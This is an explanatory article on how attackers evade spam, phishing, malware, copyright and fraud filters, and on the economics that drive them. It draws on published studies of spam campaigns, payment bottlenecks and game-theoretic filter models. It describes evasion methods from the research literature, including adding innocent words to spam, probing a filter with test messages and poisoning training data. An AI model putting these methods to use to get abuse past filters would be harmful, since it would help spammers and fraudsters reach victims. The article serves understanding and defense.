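# How attackers evade spam, copyright, malware and fraud filters, and how they profit from it

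## How content filters decide, and why they were expected to be attacked first

A content filter is a system that allows a message, file, upload, advertisement or payment, blocks it, or holds it for review. Mail providers use them to stop spam and phishing (messages that pretend to come from a bank or an employer to obtain passwords or money). Video and music platforms use them to find copied works, and social networks use them to find illegal images and fraudulent advertisements. Antivirus makers use them to detect malicious software, or malware, and banks use them to detect stolen cards. Many of these systems now rely on machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them.

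People can deliberately cause machine-learning models to make mistakes. Spammers, pirates, malware authors and fraudsters were already making money by evading filters before researchers began to study those mistakes. Several security researchers therefore expected content filters to be among the first targets when people began attacking machine learning outside the laboratory. Whether they were right depends on how the filters work in practice and how much money attackers make by evading them.

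Operators have little choice but to automate filtering because users upload so much. In the Belfer Center's 2019 policy report *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter wrote that people share over three billion images online every day, and that learned filters are the main tool, perhaps the only one, that works at this scale. In the third quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos, about 0.7% of all uploads. Automated detection accounted for 186.6 million of those removals, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*.

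### From features to an action

An email filter uses a message's text, links and attachments, along with facts about its source, such as the sending server, the age of the domain (the name after the @ sign) and how recipients treated the sender's earlier mail. Such evidence about a sender, account, domain or device is called a reputation signal, and an attacker cannot change it by rewording the message. Software turns the content and reputation signals into features, which are numbers or yes/no values, such as how often a given word occurs.

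A classifier is a model that combines the features into one score. Engineers train it on examples labeled, say, "spam" or "legitimate", and the score measures how strongly a new input resembles the spam. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, training gives each feature a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. Suppose the word "prize" adds 2 points, a link to a brand-new site adds 3, and the name of a project the recipient works on subtracts 2. A message with the word "prize" and the link scores 5, and the same message with the project's name added scores 3. If the threshold, the score at which the filter acts, is 4, the filter blocks the first message and delivers the second. A deep neural network has millions of weights instead of three, but it also produces a score, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

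An operator can match the action to the filter's score, blocking everything above a high threshold, holding items just below it for human review, and applying milder penalties to other doubtful items.

Fingerprint matching computes a compact signature of an upload (a fingerprint, or hash) and compares it with the signatures of works or images that somebody has already identified, such as a studio's film or a photograph from a police catalogue. Unrelated uploads seldom match, so an operator can act on a match with more confidence than on a classifier's score. The drawback is that matching misses anything that isn't in the database, however blatant. A classifier makes more mistakes, but it can catch a scam on the day somebody invents it.

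In practice the two methods are more alike than this suggests. If a signature changes whenever a single pixel changes, any trivial edit defeats it. Designers therefore use signatures that tolerate small edits, which means they must also set a threshold for how close a match must be.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spam filtering went through both methods within a few years. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where filters that read text could not detect it. Defenders responded with hashes of known spam images and with software that extracts words from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders began using classifiers that judged low-level visual features. Image spam has since declined, but the paper does not attribute the decline to the classifiers.

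Even content that everybody is looking for can be hard to catch. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook automatically removed 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads of the attack video, but needed additional techniques for the other 300,000, according to the Belfer Center report.

### Rare abuse and lenient thresholds

Because most uploads are legitimate, even an accurate filter can produce more false positives (legitimate uploads that it wrongly flags) than correct flags. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 10,000, or one in a thousand, are bad. Its filter catches 95% of the bad uploads and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 9,500 bad uploads and 9,990 of the 9,990,000 legitimate ones, so slightly more than half of its 19,490 flags are false positives.

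In general, let p be the share of uploads that are bad, d the share of bad uploads that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate uploads that it wrongly flags. The precision, or share of flags that are correct, is then

precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

With p = 0.001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.001, precision is 49%. Catching every bad upload would raise it only to 50%. When abuse is rare, precision depends almost entirely on f. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the operator would have to cut wrong flags to about one in 9,500 legitimate uploads.

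An operator who cannot build a better filter can still move the threshold. Lowering it catches more abuse but also blocks more legitimate content. Raising it makes the filter more lenient, so it blocks less of both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a higher threshold cuts wrong flags to 0.01% of legitimate uploads and reduces detection to 80% of bad ones. The filter now raises 8,000 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so about eight in nine flags are correct. It also lets through 2,000 bad uploads, compared with 500 at the lower threshold.

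The original filter would be much more precise on a platform with more abuse. If one upload in a hundred were bad, its precision would be 91%. Real platforms publish similar figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) covers hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed less than 1% of this content, and less than 0.1% by mistake, but about one removal in ten was an error. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures are averages over all of Meta's enforcement, including human review, so we can infer little from them about any one filter. They do show that mistaken removals can be a tiny share of uploads and still be a noticeable share of removals.

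Users complain when their posts disappear, and operators respond. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence" before removing content, and accepted that they would "catch less bad stuff". Spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta also reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. Because Meta had also decided to wait for user reports before acting on less serious violations, the higher threshold does not explain the whole drop in removals. Meta maintained in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that violating content had become no more common in most problem areas.

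When a filter wrongly blocks an advertisement, the operator also loses a paying customer. Reuters described internal Meta documents on this problem in November 2025 (the article is on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their advertisements as a deterrent. According to one document, the team that vets advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, counting both scams and legitimate advertisements blocked by mistake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% was not a hard limit. He also said that scam reports had declined in tests after Meta introduced the higher prices.

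This leaves evaders a good deal of room. A fraudulent advertiser under such a rule can stay in business without looking honest, since a rating of 94% is enough, though at a worse price. Some abuse passes without any evasion, like the 500 uploads in the worked example. More broadly, the US standards agency, NIST (2025), says that operators using machine learning in security need very few misses and very few false positives at once, and that models that have to meet both demands are susceptible to attack.

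### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes an input so that a filter already in use misclassifies it. The changed input must score below the filter's threshold and still carry the payload, the part the attacker must keep in order to gain, such as a link, a song or working code. A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts the data used to train the filter.

Research on evasion began with spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear classifier while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli stress the 2004 date because many later papers date the research to 2014, when work on image recognition made it famous. Researchers had found that they could compute changes to a picture that were too small for a person to notice but made a neural network mislabel it. An adversarial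 perturbation is a change computed to alter a model's output while keeping the content usable.

Attackers can poison a filter's training data to make it block legitimate content or let malicious content through. NIST describes a 2008 attack on spam filters in which Blaine Nelson and colleagues wrote "spam" full of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on those messages began to flag legitimate mail, and enough false positives make a filter useless to its owner. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes how an attacker could get malware past antivirus software by first circulating a harmless program that resembles it, so that the model learns to treat the shared traits as safe.

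The difficulty of evading a filter depends on what the attacker knows about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. Researchers use this setting mainly to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can learn only from queries, which are trial submissions that show how the filter responds. The filter may return a numerical score, which shows whether a change helped, or only a verdict, which reveals much less. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. A researcher with free access to a model can easily run that many, but a spammer might lose the account first.

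A transfer attack avoids most of the queries to the real filter. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds an input that evades it, and then uses that input against the real filter. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

Biggio and Roli object that "black-box" can suggest an attacker who knows nothing. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and roughly what it was built to examine. Without that knowledge, the attacker could not choose changes that have any effect. Adding code that never runs, for example, does not affect a detector that monitors how a program behaves.

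### The forecast

Comiter's Belfer Center report listed content filters first among the five areas that attacks on machine learning would affect most immediately. The others were the military, law enforcement, human tasks that AI is taking over, and civil society. The terrorist group ISIS had recruited successfully through social networks, and Comiter expected future "organizations of malice" to copy it. If better filters blocked these organizations, they were likely to be the first to use such attacks against the filters.

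The attackers Comiter had in mind were mostly extremists, propagandists and people who distribute images of child abuse. Other researchers pointed to the money attackers could make. Biggio and Roli attributed the growing sophistication of phishing and malware to an underground economy that makes it easy to profit from a successful attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues observed in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that spam and malware detection already had economically motivated attackers, unlike many of the threats in the research literature.

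Filters also looked like easy targets for technical reasons. A file reaches the filter exactly as its author saved it, so even invisible changes arrive intact, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to work at many distances and angles, through the camera of a moving car. An attacker who knows nothing about a filter can easily keep uploading variants until one stays up, then reuse the change that worked. Successful attacks are also harder to notice than a large data theft or a system shutdown, which the victim usually finds out about, because an upload that gets past a filter looks to the operator like all the others that passed.

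Comiter also expected attacks to require less skill. Deepfakes, synthetic videos that put one person's face on another's body, depend on difficult research, but amateurs made them in large numbers once someone had packaged the method as an app. Comiter thought turning existing attack software into a one-click tool would be "a weekend project". Shared filters would increase the damage, because many websites rent the same filter from one supplier and a change that defeats it works on all of them.

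Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Retrying is easy only while the operator ignores repeated attempts, and in the Belfer Center report Comiter recommends watching for users who submit the same image a hundred times, though he admits that such a user may be a developer running tests. Successful evasion can also be noticed, since users report what filters miss. Comiter also concedes that a successful attack on a social network's extremism filter leaves the network no worse off than if it had never installed one, which is a good reason to keep the filter but does not discourage attackers.

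Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, started from a different worry. They doubted that the fast-growing research on defences against adversarial perturbations described an attack anyone would bother to carry out. Well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives a random example and may alter it only by a tiny amount. Gilmer and colleagues asked instead what real attackers are free to submit, and distinguished five cases:

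- *Indistinguishable changes.* The attacker must start from a given example, and nobody may be able to see the difference. They looked for a real system where an attacker would face this restriction and found no compelling one.
- *Content-preserving changes.* The attacker must start from a given work but may change it visibly. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers will put up with it because they want to see the fight.
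- *Non-suspicious inputs.* Anything goes that would not alarm a person who is present, such as a television advertisement that triggers a voice assistant.
- *Content-constrained inputs.* Anything goes that carries the payload. Spam and malware belong here.
- *Unconstrained inputs.* Anything goes at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

A spammer has far more freedom than the attackers in the perturbation papers, because a spammer can write each message from scratch with the filter in mind and doesn't have to stay close to an original. This makes evasion easier and computed perturbations less necessary. Gilmer and colleagues asked for every scenario whether a motivated attacker would choose such perturbations over a method that involves no machine learning. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.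 Malware authors already had programs that encrypt their payload and vary the decryption routine, and would care about a detector's features only when that helped them.

Comiter and Gilmer et al. thus agree that filters are a realistic target but differ on the methods attackers will use. One forecast is that people will evade learned filters for gain. This was already true of spam in 2004, so further examples prove very little. A bolder forecast is that attackers will adopt methods aimed at the learned model itself (computed perturbations, substitute models, systematic queries, poisoning), and will use them against content filters sooner than against other systems.

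For the bolder forecast to hold, the material that defenders catch would have to show traces of those methods. Cropped videos and misspelled words do not count, because attackers can think of them without any theory of machine learning. The methods would also have to beat the entire system. Lohn expected attacks on machine learning to become common, but thought the attacker's main difficulty was that a model is only one of several components. For example, even if an email's text looks innocent, a filter can still check the history of the server that sent it.

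An evasion must also keep working long enough to be worth the effort of finding it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage whenever the attacker must move first, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a new model on them. Comiter's forecast, by contrast, depends on attackers retrying without punishment, their successes staying unnoticed, and tools reaching people who could not have built them.

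An attack also has to be more profitable than the attacker's alternatives. Gilmer and colleagues note that even a faulty malware classifier can be worth running if it relies on features that are expensive for the attacker to change. Showing in a laboratory that a filter can fail therefore doesn't establish whether anyone will attack it for profit.

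## What evading a filter is worth

A spammer who gets a message past a filter earns nothing unless somebody then pays, and bears the cost of sending it either way. Whether an attack is worth making depends on every step between sending and payment:

profit = N × q × r × m − N × c − F − L

N is the number of items the attacker sends or uploads. The pass rate, q, is the share that gets past the filter. The conversion rate, r, is the share of delivered items that end in a payment, and m is the attacker's income from each payment. The cost of sending each item is c, and the fixed cost of developing the evasion is F. L is the expected loss from bans, seizures and arrest (the probability of each multiplied by its cost to the attacker).

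Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spammer sends a million messages and a fifth of them get past the filter. One delivered message in 100,000 produces a sale, and each sale brings in $50, so the spammer takes in $100 from two sales. If sending costs $40, evading the filter costs $20 and the expected loss is $10, the spammer makes a profit of $30.

Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even pass rate:

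break-even q = (N × c + F + L) / (N × r × m)

The denominator is what the campaign would earn without a filter, here $500. The spammer has to cover $70 in costs, so the campaign breaks even when 14% of the messages pass. If the formula gives more than 100%, the campaign would lose money even without a filter, so better evasion cannot make it profitable.

We can judge a new evasion method in the same way. If it costs D to develop and raises the pass rate by Δq, it repays its cost once

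N × Δq × r × m > D

In the example, going from 20% to 30% adds $50 per million messages, so a method that costs $5,000 to develop pays for itself after 100 million messages. A small spammer may never send that many, but a large one could within days, provided the defender hasn't retrained the filter by then.

This assumes that the method changes only the pass rate, which is often false. Misspelled words and cropped pictures put customers off. An attacker who doubles q but halves r gains nothing.

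The income m also depends on how the attacker makes money. A pirate may collect streaming royalties or make false ownership claims, and a programmer may earn more by selling an evasion tool than by using it.

### What one spam campaign earned

The conversion rate is the hardest of these quantities to measure because it depends on how millions of recipients respond to spam. Before 2008, the only evidence was anecdotal. For example, an IBM researcher was widely quoted as claiming that a single network of infected computers, Storm, earned "millions and millions of dollars every day" from spam.

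Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam led to a sale by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's operators used some infected computers to relay instructions to others that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight relays and replaced the links in the spam that passed through them. Recipients who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Its shopping cart worked, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, and the researchers counted that click as a sale. They excluded visits by automated crawlers, which security companies use to inspect advertised sites. They defended the study as ethical because the same people would have received the same spam anyway, with a more dangerous link.

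The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, with messages going out on 19 of them.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88 in total, or about $98 each. There was one sale for every 12 million messages sent, or one for every 3 million that a mail server accepted.

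Pharmacies of this kind paid spammers a commission of 40–50%, so m in the formula was at most about $49 and the whole campaign earned roughly $1,370. Paying someone else to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages. At $80, this campaign would have cost about $27,800, or nearly $1,000 for every $98 sale. If the pass rate is the share of messages that mail servers accept, the break-even rate is 484%, so a spammer who rented delivery would have lost money even if every server had accepted every message.

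Yet Storm's pharmacy spam continued, and Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's operators were sending it for themselves, so they paid no rental price. The pharmacy campaign went to nearly the same mix of addresses as the campaigns that spread Storm's own malware, and only the operators had a reason to run those. The operators' main cost would then have been labor, which the researchers put at "two or three good programmers".

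The researchers estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's network. Scaling up from that share, they estimated that the pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. A full year at the active rate would have brought in about $3.5 million in sales, half of it commission.

Kanich and colleagues call the study a single data point and "caution strongly" against using its conversion rates in any other context. Nobody entered a card number, so some of the 28 buyers might have changed their minds or had their cards declined. Repeat orders, which the study could not count, would have raised the revenue. With only 28 buyers, chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain by a third or more in either direction, and the scaling factor of 1.5% is itself an estimate. By these estimates, rented delivery cost about 20 times what the spam earned, and none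 of these uncertainties is likely to close a gap that wide.

### How profit changes with the pass rate

The pass rate matters a great deal to a spammer who owns the network. The table starts with the yearly commission of $1.75 million at the measured pass rate and scales it up and down for other pass rates. The only cost it includes is a fixed $300,000 a year for programmers, an invented figure.

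| Share of messages accepted | Commission per year | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,680,000 | $3,380,000 |
| 23.8% (measured) | $1,750,000 | $1,450,000 |
| 10% | $735,000 | $435,000 |
| 5% | $368,000 | $68,000 |
| 2% | $147,000 | −$153,000 |

The spammer breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 4%. If defenders cut the rate from 23.8% to 10%, the spammer would lose 70% of the profit but still make money.

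By the same arithmetic, raising acceptance from 23.8% to 30% would bring in about $1,250 more a day. A method that cost $20,000 to develop would have to keep working for 16 days to recover that cost, or for more than four years if the spammer had a hundredth of Storm's volume.

Storm's machines did not stay useful for nearly that long. Kanich and colleagues found that 81% of the machines that reported deliveries appeared on a public blocklist of computers known to send spam. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam. For the others, the median time to listing was an hour and a half. Disguising a message's text does not stop the sending machine from being listed, so the spammer also has to keep infecting new computers. Storm did this by sending fake postcards that asked people to install a program.

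Most providers also sort the mail their servers accept into an inbox and a junk folder. To test this filtering, the researchers had Storm send its spam to test accounts as well. Gmail put about 7 pharmacy messages in 100,000 in the inbox and Yahoo about 2, while Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, on a slightly permissive setting, let through 131 in 100,000. The researchers could not measure the inbox rate across all recipients, but many smaller mail domains appeared to have no effective filter, and a good share of the 10,522 visitors were probably users of those domains.

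This changes the conclusion for the spammer who rents delivery and needs 20 times the income. If the overall inbox rate was below about 5%, evading the inbox filters well enough could in principle have raised income that much, but at a higher rate even perfect evasion would have fallen short. Both calculations assume that people behind strong filters would buy as readily as people behind weak ones. They might not, since response rates varied widely between countries, and the researchers attributed this to the quality of filtering and to how much users had learned about spam.

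The other two factors, r and m, can vary much more than the pass rate. In *Give and Take*, Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) studied scams that promise to double any cryptocurrency the victim sends. They matched scam posts on Twitter from 2022 and scam livestreams on YouTube from 2023 and early 2024 with payments on public blockchains. About one in 1,000 scam tweets produced a victim, as did 4 in 100,000 livestream views. The scammers took about $4.62 million from some 900 senders, or roughly $5,000 each, compared with $98 for Storm's customers.

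Revenue was about $6 per tweet. If each attempt to post one cost 10 cents (again an invented figure), the scammer would break even with one attempt in sixty getting through. A filter that stopped 95% of attempts would have caused Storm's pharmacy business heavy losses at the rental price, but it would leave this scam comfortably profitable.

The typical scammer earns less than the average, however. Half of the Twitter revenue came from 24 payments. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than half of the scam sites promoted on Twitter, and about two thirds of those promoted on YouTube, received any payment. They also warn that a rate per tweet can't be compared with a rate per view, because nobody knows how many people saw each tweet.

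### Payment as the scarce resource

All of this assumes that willing customers can pay. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) asked what spammers need after someone clicks, and which of those things would be hardest to replace.

A single sale could involve many parties. In one purchase, an infected computer sent an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a domain a Russian company had registered nine days earlier. The domain's name server was in China and the shop's web server was in Brazil. The checkout page came from an address in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later a package arrived from Chennai in India. The spammer ran very little of this. Most spammers worked as affiliates, bringing in customers for a commission while a central program supplied the shop, the payment processing and the goods.

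The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They visited sites covering 98% of those links, grouped pages with similar content, and traced the shops to 45 affiliate programs and brands selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 orders, of which 76 got as far as card authorization. This let them see which bank was collecting the money for the seller.

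There were only 13 such banks. When the researchers weighted each program by the amount of spam that advertised it, three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the goods. Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, and one Russian registrar accounted for almost 40% of the advertised domains. But this didn't make registration a bottleneck, because hundreds of registrars sell domains and a spammer who loses one can buy another for less than a dollar. Hosting is also easy to replace, for as little as $30 a month.

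A new merchant account, which a shop needs to take cards, is much harder to get. The bank, the card network and a payment processor all have to agree, and few banks knowingly accept this kind of business. Levchenko and colleagues could not find a provider who would open an account in under five days, and those they found withheld part of the takings in case of trouble. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but they moved almost entirely among the same 13, and only one new bank appeared.

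In the formula, a blocked bank account sets m to zero for every customer at once, however many messages pass the filter. At Storm's estimated commission of about $4,800 a day, five days without card payments would cost a spammer about $24,000, while losing a domain costs a dollar and perhaps a few hours of sales. Every other affiliate of the same program would also lose money over those five days. Most anti-spam products attacked delivery, which spammers had learned to replace cheaply.

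Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse certain online card payments to the few banks that served spammers. With a modest number of test purchases, investigators could update the list of these banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. US card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling. The researchers did not test the proposal, and they expected political resistance. It was unclear whether the sales were illegal where the spammers' banks were based, and American banks had weaker legal grounds for refusing payments for herbal remedies, which were largely unregulated.

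The proposal also only reaches attackers who sell things for card payments. The cryptocurrency scammers need no merchant account, and their victims cannot reverse a payment. But Liu and colleagues found that at least 58% of the payments came from centralized exchanges, companies that hold and trade cryptocurrency for their customers. An exchange could warn a customer or delay a large transfer if it learned in time which addresses belonged to scammers. This would stop payments at the victim's exchange instead of the seller's bank, but it could not work by cutting off a small set of complicit firms, because the victims' exchanges are not such a set.

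### Filters as a game

So far we have assumed that the filter stays fixed while the attacker calculates what evading it is worth. In reality, a defender who knows how attackers calculate this can choose the filter accordingly, and the attacker can respond. Game theory studies such situations, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave both sides costs and gains. Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a score for each word according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A message above the threshold has a gap to close. (In the last section's example, a message scored 5 against a threshold of 4, so its gap was 1.) Every change to the message has a price. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, and makes them only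 if

cost of the cheapest sufficient changes < gain from getting the message through

If no disguise is cheap enough, the attacker sends the message as it is and the filter blocks it.

The defender can run the same calculation. When a message looks innocent, the improved filter works out for which spam messages it would have been the easiest disguise. It adds up how common those originals are and compares the total with how often legitimate senders write such a message.

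In one experiment, Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, and let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the additions and all 481 after them. The improved filter missed 93 after the additions. It flagged no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter flagged two. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one missed 164.

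This recovery depends on the defender knowing exactly what the spammer will do. The researchers also let the two sides continue for many rounds, and in the word-adding version they never reached a stable outcome. The spammer adds words typical of honest mail, and the retrained filter treats those words as suspicious. The spammer then drops them, the filter stops treating them as suspicious after the next retraining, and the spammer uses them again.

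Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for the stable outcome directly. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Their attacker chooses a pattern of behavior v, collects a reward R(v), and loses a fixed amount if the filter detects it:

expected payoff = R(v) − (probability of detection) × (cost of detection)

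In this model, the defender weighs the benefit of catching attacks against the harm from false alarms, and has to randomize. Suppose a fraudulent phone app can earn $100, $200 or $300 before the app store reviews it, depending on how aggressively it behaves, and that detection costs its maker $400 in future income. If the store always removes the $300 version and never the others, the maker will publish the $200 version every time. If the store catches the $100, $200 and $300 versions with probabilities of 0%, 25% and 50%, each is worth $100 on average, so the maker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

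In the general case too, the probability of detection should rise with the attacker's reward. The attacker's best response is to imitate the distribution of normal behavior, but only among the patterns with the highest rewards. This helps explain why a fixed rule, such as Meta's reported 95% threshold for banning advertisers, is weak against anyone who can find out the threshold. However, charging suspicious advertisers more does reduce what they gain from staying just under it.

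These models assume that defenders and attackers know much more than they do. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains, and that the attacker also knows the filter's exact weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to evade it. The defender's ignorance of the attacker is just as serious a problem. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, replaced the known attacker with a range of possible ones. They drew the attacker's gains and beliefs at random many times, computed the best attack for each draw, and used the results as a forecast. The forecast requires a guess about what the attacker believes about the filter, which in turn depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. This chain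 of guesses has no natural end, so in practice modelers stop when they have no more information to add.

In the app example, the attacker gets the reward whether or not the store detects the fraud. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, argue that this assumption is unreasonable in cases such as bank fraud, where blocking a transfer also denies the attacker the reward. Their model allows any payoff for detected and undetected attacks, and several types of attacker whom the defender cannot tell apart. The defender still has to randomize, but the best filters have a simple form with few adjustable numbers, which the defender can learn from labeled examples.

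More important for the economics, Roussillon and Loiseau fix the share of inputs that are attacks, so their attackers can change their disguise but cannot give up. The break-even formula, by contrast, allows for giving up. If a filter pushes the pass rate below break-even, attackers may leave, even if the filter would look mediocre in a model where they have to keep attacking. The equilibrium models are therefore a better guide to how attackers will disguise themselves than to how many there will be.

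### Attackers who do not need a profit

The attackers described above stop when they lose money. The extremists and propagandists in the Belfer Center's forecast have other reasons to evade filters, as do people who want to humiliate or threaten someone they know.

A propagandist gains from every view and doesn't need to make a sale. The people who kept uploading the Christchurch video, for example, had nothing to sell. The tiny conversion rates that limit spammers don't apply to such attackers, and they have no merchant account for a bank to close. They try to reach as many people as their budget allows. Raising the cost per item still reduces how much they get through, but no pass rate is low enough to make them quit for lack of profit, because they never meant to make one.

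Someone with a personal grudge may need to reach only one recipient. This favors the defender, because the attacker cannot make up for a low pass rate with volume. But the attacker may spend an evening rewording a single message, which would be unprofitable for a spammer who earns a few thousandths of a cent per message. Losing an account also matters little to an attacker who made no money from it.

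In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, these attackers value getting through more and will go to greater lengths to disguise their content. A defender who has tuned a filter against spammers will therefore underestimate them. Roussillon and Loiseau's model, which allows several types of attacker, could represent the mixture, but the defender would have to estimate how common each type is and how much harm it does. Researchers can reconstruct a profit-seeker's gains from prices and payments, as the Storm and cryptocurrency studies did, but no comparable record exists of how much a propagandist or a stalker values being seen.

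## Spam and phishing filters

Spammers can evade a simple learned filter by adding innocent words to a message, because such a filter adds up its evidence one word at a time. In a naive Bayes filter, the score of a message is

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over its words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and each other term is the weight of one word. With base-2 logarithms, a word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds 2 points, and a word about 1.4 times as common in legitimate mail subtracts half a point.

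Suppose a message advertising pills scores 5 and the filter blocks anything that scores 3 or more. The spammer adds five words, such as "agenda" and "minutes", that each subtract 0.5. The score falls to 2.5, and the message gets through with its link and sales pitch intact. This works because the filter scores each word separately, without checking whether the added words have anything to do with the pills.

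### How many words it takes

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words spammers would need to add to real spam to get it past a filter. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both add up word weights, but maximum entropy sets the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible, and it missed 31% less spam. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages (queries) in brackets.

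| How the spammer picks the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | backfires | backfires |
| The most frequent words in English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| The first useful words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The strongest words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

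Adding random words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their mail with them. Adding frequent English words helped, but a spammer would need about a thousand of them. Far fewer words are needed if the spammer picks ones that are more common in ordinary English than in spam. Anyone can find these without access to the filter by comparing published word counts with an archive of spam.

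For the last two methods, the spammer needs an account behind the same filter to see which test messages arrive. The more accurate filter was easier to evade this way. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail was a word that carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A spammer who found the few strongest words therefore needed only nine words.

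Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, partly because users had mislabeled some of it. Few mail providers could accept so many false positives. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a more lenient threshold, with a 5% false positive rate, the filters became easier to evade. A lenient threshold is closer to the score of a typical spam message, so the spammer has to change the score less.

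### Retraining

The defender can retrain the filter on the padded spam. Once spammers use "agenda" as often as office workers do, its weight rises from −0.5 to about zero. If the same happens to the other four words in the example, the message scores 5 again and the filter blocks it.

Lowd and Meek retrained two filters with 5,000 messages in which they had padded the spam, and gave these messages extra weight. Before retraining, padding had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack, and the largest loss was 0.15%.

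But the simulated spammer kept drawing on the same list of 1,000 words, so the experiment shows only that a filter can recover from a list it has seen. It doesn't show who wins if the spammer keeps finding new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster. In the simulations by Dalvi and colleagues, the two sides kept returning to earlier strategies.

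Lowd and Meek expected other defenses to work less well. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could copy real paragraphs containing words that help spam get through, or have a language model write sentences around those words. A filter could also give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer could send more tests and average the results, and the deliberate mistakes would hurt legitimate users.

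Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral and trust only words that an outsider could not easily guess a particular person uses. This suits a filter trained on one person's mail. Lowd and Meek had to train one filter for all Hotmail users because each user had labeled too few messages to train a personal filter.

### Hidden text in 2026

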